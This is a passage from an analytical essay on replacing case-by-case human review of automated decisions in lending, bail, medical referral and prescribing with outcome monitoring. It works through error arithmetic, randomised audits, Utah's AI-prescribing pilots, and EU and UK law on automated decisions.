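Reviewing 10,000 applications at ten minutes each takes nearly 1,700 hours, close to a year's work for one person. Review also delays decisions, which can do harm. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, director of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, gave long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers as reasons to test automated prescribing.

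A stronger argument is that review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose, as in the earlier example with planted test cases, that reviewers correct 60% of a system's wrong decisions and overturn 2% of its right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 decisions.

| Wrong before review | Corrected by reviewers | Made wrong by reviewers | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
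| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above f/(c + f), where c is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct (60% here) and f is the share of right decisions that they change to wrong ones (2%). The threshold here is 3.2%. Reviewers who were useful when the software was poor can therefore add more errors than they remove once it improves, even though their own work is no worse. About 90% of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

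In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, so the policies give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty software. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that a general right to a human decision would serve people well, and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

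Green, however, would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. The argument therefore does not lead directly to outcome monitoring. If reviewers can't catch an algorithm's mistakes and nobody can measure its outcomes, the agency may have no good reason to use it.

### The case for keeping it

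Outcome monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, usually to many people. In the earlier loan example, the best method took nine months to detect a rise in the default rate from 5% to 7%, and by then the lender had made loans that would produce 100 extra defaults. A lender can treat those defaults as a business cost, but a hospital can't treat 100 missed cancers that way.

Outcome monitoring also misses false denials, so it would not reveal an update that made the software deny thousands of sound borrowers. A reviewer who read those files might ask why the software was denying so many applications that looked sound.

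Even a perfect estimate of the error rate does not help a person whose case was decided wrongly. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to challenge automated decisions. Their argument supports giving people a hearing when they ask for one. This takes much less work than reviewing every case in advance, but it helps only people who know that something went wrong and are able to complain.

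Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, and a machine never is. No audit can answer this objection, because it would still apply if the machine made fewer mistakes. The objection is much stronger against letting software jail someone than against letting it choose an acne cream.

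Doctors have made the more practical objection that a decision may look routine when it isn't. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board argued that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", such as checking for side effects and new drug interactions, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

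### How automation removes the evidence needed to audit it

Most of the methods for recovering missing outcomes rely on people having treated similar cases differently, but a program with a fixed cut-off treats similar cases alike.

| Method | Variation it relies on | What remains after a fixed cut-off replaces the officers |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by recorded facts | Officers approve some applicants of a kind and deny others | No loans to reweight below the cut-off |
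| Contraction and extrapolation | Some officers are lenient and others strict | One standard for every applicant |
| Comparing software with officers | Officers approve people the software would deny | Old decisions, which become less relevant each year |
| Random approvals | A lottery | The lottery, if the lender runs one |

The evidence that algorithms can outperform bail judges came from courts where judges disagreed with one another. If a court acted on that evidence by letting an algorithm decide every case, it could not repeat the study later to check that the finding still held.

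Suppose a lender's software denies 4,000 of every 10,000 applicants, and a quarter of those denied would default if given loans. Two years later the local economy has improved, and only a tenth would. False denials have risen from 3,000 to 3,600 per 10,000 applications, but repayment records for approved loans might not change. If the lender had kept approving 1% of the denied applicants at random, about 50 of every 200 such loans would default at the old rate and 20 at the new one, a difference far too large to be chance.

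Some variation in who gets approved may remain by accident. A software update can move the cut-off, so the lender approves people this year whom it would have denied last year, though other things will have changed too. Applicants it denies may also borrow from a competitor with different standards, and their credit reports will show whether they repaid. The lender loses this evidence if its competitors buy the same software.

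A lender can also keep officers deciding a random 5% of applications without seeing the software's answer. The software decides the rest alone, and the Wisconsin bail trial had no such group of cases. The lender can then compare the software with the officers using the same arithmetic that gave the effect of advice in a trial, without knowing what any denied applicant would have done.

In the loan book, the algorithm's share of wrong decisions is 1 percentage point lower than the officers' if 10% of the disputed applicants would default. If only 500 applications go to officers, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a small lender would detect only a serious failure. But sending some applications to officers also keeps some of them in practice, in case the lender has to switch the software off.

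Another option is to let the software approve applications but never deny them. It might approve the safest 5,000 of the 10,000 and pass the rest to officers. This halves the work of review and ensures that a person looks at every application that is refused. If the lender assigns the remaining cases to officers at random, it also preserves disagreement among officers where outcomes are scarcest. The lender should mix in some applications that the software would have approved, because officers who know they see only those it did not approve may refuse too readily.

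### Questions to settle before removing review

An organisation should first ask whether it will see outcomes after both approvals and denials. If it sees them only after approvals, monitoring can replace the individual review of approvals, but the organisation still needs either to approve a random sample of the cases it would otherwise deny or to have a person review denials.

It should then work out how much harm could build up before anyone noticed a fault:

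extra harm = cases decided before detection × rise in the rate of bad outcomes

For the lender whose default rate rose by 2 percentage points, the extra harm is 100 defaults (5,000 × 2%). The organisation should decide beforehand how much extra harm it would accept, based on whether it can undo that harm. A lender can write off a debt or offer a loan to someone it wrongly refused. At a clinic that decides 500 cases a month, a fault that raised the death rate by 0.1 percentage points would cause one extra death every two months on average. If deaths take six months to appear in the records, decisions made before the first extra death becomes visible will lead to about three more. Monitoring cannot replace individual review at this clinic, because those deaths cannot be undone and one death would not be enough to reveal the fault.

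Outcome monitoring also needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. A lender that makes 30 loans a month would expect 18 defaults from a year's loans at a 5% default rate and 25 at 7%, a difference that chance could well produce. Small organisations that use the same version of the same software can pool their records, but only if they serve similar people and record outcomes in the same way.

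The next question is whether the organisation can ethically and legally decide some cases at random. If it can't, and people no longer make any of the decisions, it will have to rely on old evidence about the kinds of cases it denies.

Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop the system, a written rule for when to stop it, and staff to take over. Staffing is easy to neglect, and an organisation that dismisses all its reviewers to save money may be unable to act on a warning because nobody is left to do the work. If nobody can stop the system, or if a single undetected fault could do more irreversible harm than the organisation would accept, it should keep individual review whatever the other answers are.

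The table applies these questions to four kinds of decision. The answers are typical ones, and a particular lender or clinic may differ.

| | Small loans | Pretrial release | Referral to a specialist | Minor prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after both decisions? | Only for loans made | Only partly for people in jail | Yes, if later diagnoses reach the records | Yes, if patients answer follow-up questions |
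| How soon? | Weeks or months | Months | Months or years | Weeks or months |
| Can the organisation undo the harm? | Mostly | No | Often not | Usually |
| Enough cases? | At a large lender | In a large city | Too few for rare diseases | Yes, if many patients enrol |
| Random decisions possible? | Yes, extra approvals | Only extra releases in borderline cases | Yes, extra referrals | Yes, between software and a doctor |
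| Who can stop it? | The lender | The court | The clinic | The company or the regulator |
| Result | Monitor approvals, approve some denials at random, and review refusals on request | A judge decides every detention | Software may add referrals, and a clinician checks refusals | Withdraw review in stages |

Outcome monitoring works best for small loans because they finish quickly. An auditor can get several rounds of evidence in a year from three-month loans, but might not get even one from mortgages.

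The result for pretrial release holds because nobody can give back a month spent in jail, and because courts have few ways to learn which detentions were needless. It doesn't depend on judges being better than algorithms, and the evidence suggests that many are not. A court could still let software release people with very low risk scores without waiting for a judge, and monitor what those people do after release. Potential victims bear the risk of that policy, so the court should set a limit on new offences in advance.

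Even a busy clinic may have too few cases for outcome monitoring to replace individual review of referral decisions. Suppose software declines to refer 6,000 patients a year, of whom 0.5%, or 30, have cancer. If the clinic refers 2% of those 6,000 patients at random, it will examine 120 people and find fewer than one cancer on average. It would need about 2,000 random referrals to reliably tell a cancer rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. Cancer registries may eventually reveal the missed cases without any random referrals, but too late to help those patients.

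### Withdrawing review in stages in Utah

Utah has begun to test the gradual replacement of individual review in prescribing for acne. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together relax a state rule temporarily for one company. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software examines an adult's questionnaire answers and photographs of their face, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. The software can't prescribe pills, and it must pass severe cases to a clinician.

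ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's blog post, which set out three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a similar plan for its pilots.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | What the review can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Prescriptions that physicians think wrong, before they do harm |
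| Two | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | The same errors, up to a week late |
| Three | All later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Common errors, and rare ones that somebody reports |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports a stricter timetable, with daily checks in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

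To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. The 95% target tests agreement reasonably well. If each patient has one prescription and physicians would accept 90% of the software's choices in the long run, the software has a 6% chance of reaching 95% in the first 100 prescriptions. If the long-run rate is exactly 95%, it has a 38% chance of missing the target.

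Having two physicians also lets the state learn how often competent doctors disagree with each other, which it needs to know to interpret the target. If each physician independently accepts 97% of sound prescriptions, both will accept only about 94% of them. Flawless software would then fall just short of the target if agreement meant approval by both.

The target for adverse events is much weaker. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none is 90% in the first 100 patients and 61% in 500. The first two stages can therefore rule out frequent serious reactions but not rare ones.

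If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and a fault affects one of them each month, each monthly sample has a 10% chance of including the affected prescription. After six months, there is still a 53% chance that no sample has included one. Reviewing every reported side effect will help with faults that make patients visibly worse. It will do less for a patient who has a different skin disease, uses an ineffective cream for months and never complains.

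### Agreement with doctors or better skin?

The review in all three stages mainly measures whether physicians would have made the same choice as the software. If they judge from the same photographs and questionnaire, they will also miss whatever those leave out. Nolla's figure for agreement between clinicians and its software before the pilot, more than 96% according to ASCO AI in Oncology, has the same limitation.

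The pilot collects some outcomes. KSL reports that patients answer weekly check-ins, that those who don't improve move to a clinician, and that the company's monthly reports to the state include any outcomes it has observed. But neither of the company's two named targets measures whether acne improves, and the timetable would make such a target hard to use. The first stage may last only four weeks and the second only eight, while acne creams often take two or three months to work fully. The company could therefore enter the third stage before it knows how most patients in the second fared.

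Patients who see no benefit may also cancel their subscriptions and stop answering. Suppose 300 of 500 patients reply after three months, and 210 of them have improved. That is 70% of those who replied, but the share of all 500 who improved could be from 42% to 82%. The state should therefore require the company to follow up patients who leave.

Even complete follow-up would not show whether a doctor would have done better. The state could find out by offering a random half of eligible patients a remote appointment with a doctor instead. With 250 patients in each group and about 70% improving, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points. Slides from the State of Utah list structured, monitored trials as one possible model for overseeing medical AI and include monitoring for adverse outcomes in another.

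The older Doctronic pilot used this kind of review. During the first five months, the software recommended renewing 72% of prescriptions, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raised the figure to 97%. This method can only raise agreement, because nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician approved. If second physicians had also checked the 91% and questioned 6% of them, they would have found nearly as many new disagreements as they resolved.

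The software passed the other 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Because the software could not refuse anyone on its own, these reviews provide evidence about false denials that an ordinary lender never gets. A co-founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the 91% figure will apply only to the old version, and physicians should review the newly approved kind of case in full. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, similarly warned of "scope creep" as vendors change a tool after its initial approval.

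Utah has already made one of its tests stricter. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 190-plus drugs on its list. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately. Even 250 cases without a serious error are consistent with a serious error rate of about 1.2% in each group.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that most outcome measures would come in later phases, once the evidence on safety was stronger. Checking safety first is sensible, but outcomes from the first phase are the natural baseline for the later ones. If the state doesn't measure how patients do while a physician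 approves every renewal, it won't be able to tell whether they do worse when that stops.

The state's provisions for stopping a pilot are better developed. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, pause automatic prescribing and return to full physician review. The state can also end an agreement at any time. But returning to full review would require enough physicians. Reviewing 10,000 prescriptions a month at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, the work of roughly five full-time doctors.

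A licensed physician remains the named prescriber throughout, patients can still sue for malpractice, and companies must have insurance or funds to cover claims. These rules help patients get compensation if they know a prescription harmed them. They don't ensure that a doctor sees each prescription before the patient receives it.

### What the law requires

A Utah draft bill of 24 November 2026 would define meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Weekly checks afterwards and monthly samples would not meet that definition.

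The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires both human oversight and monitoring for high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, and the article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Outcome monitoring can therefore meet much of Article 72 and help overseers under Article 14, but it can't replace people who are able to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, originally due to apply from August 2026, so organisations need to check which dates now apply.

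As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives each person a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't avoid the rule by having an officer sign off on whatever the score implies. In 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article.

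The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with more permissive rules. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. It generally allows such decisions, but the organisation must tell people about significant ones, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The Act sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

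Outcome monitoring alone cannot satisfy the European or British rules on individual decisions, however good the average results are, because both entitle people to have a person look at their case if they ask. Neither set of rules requires a person to check every case beforehand, provided the law permits the automated decision. If the lender in the loan book denied 4,000 of 10,000 applicants and 11.5% of those denied asked for a review, its officers would have 460 files to read instead of 10,000. Patients appealed Medicare Advantage denials at that rate in 2024.
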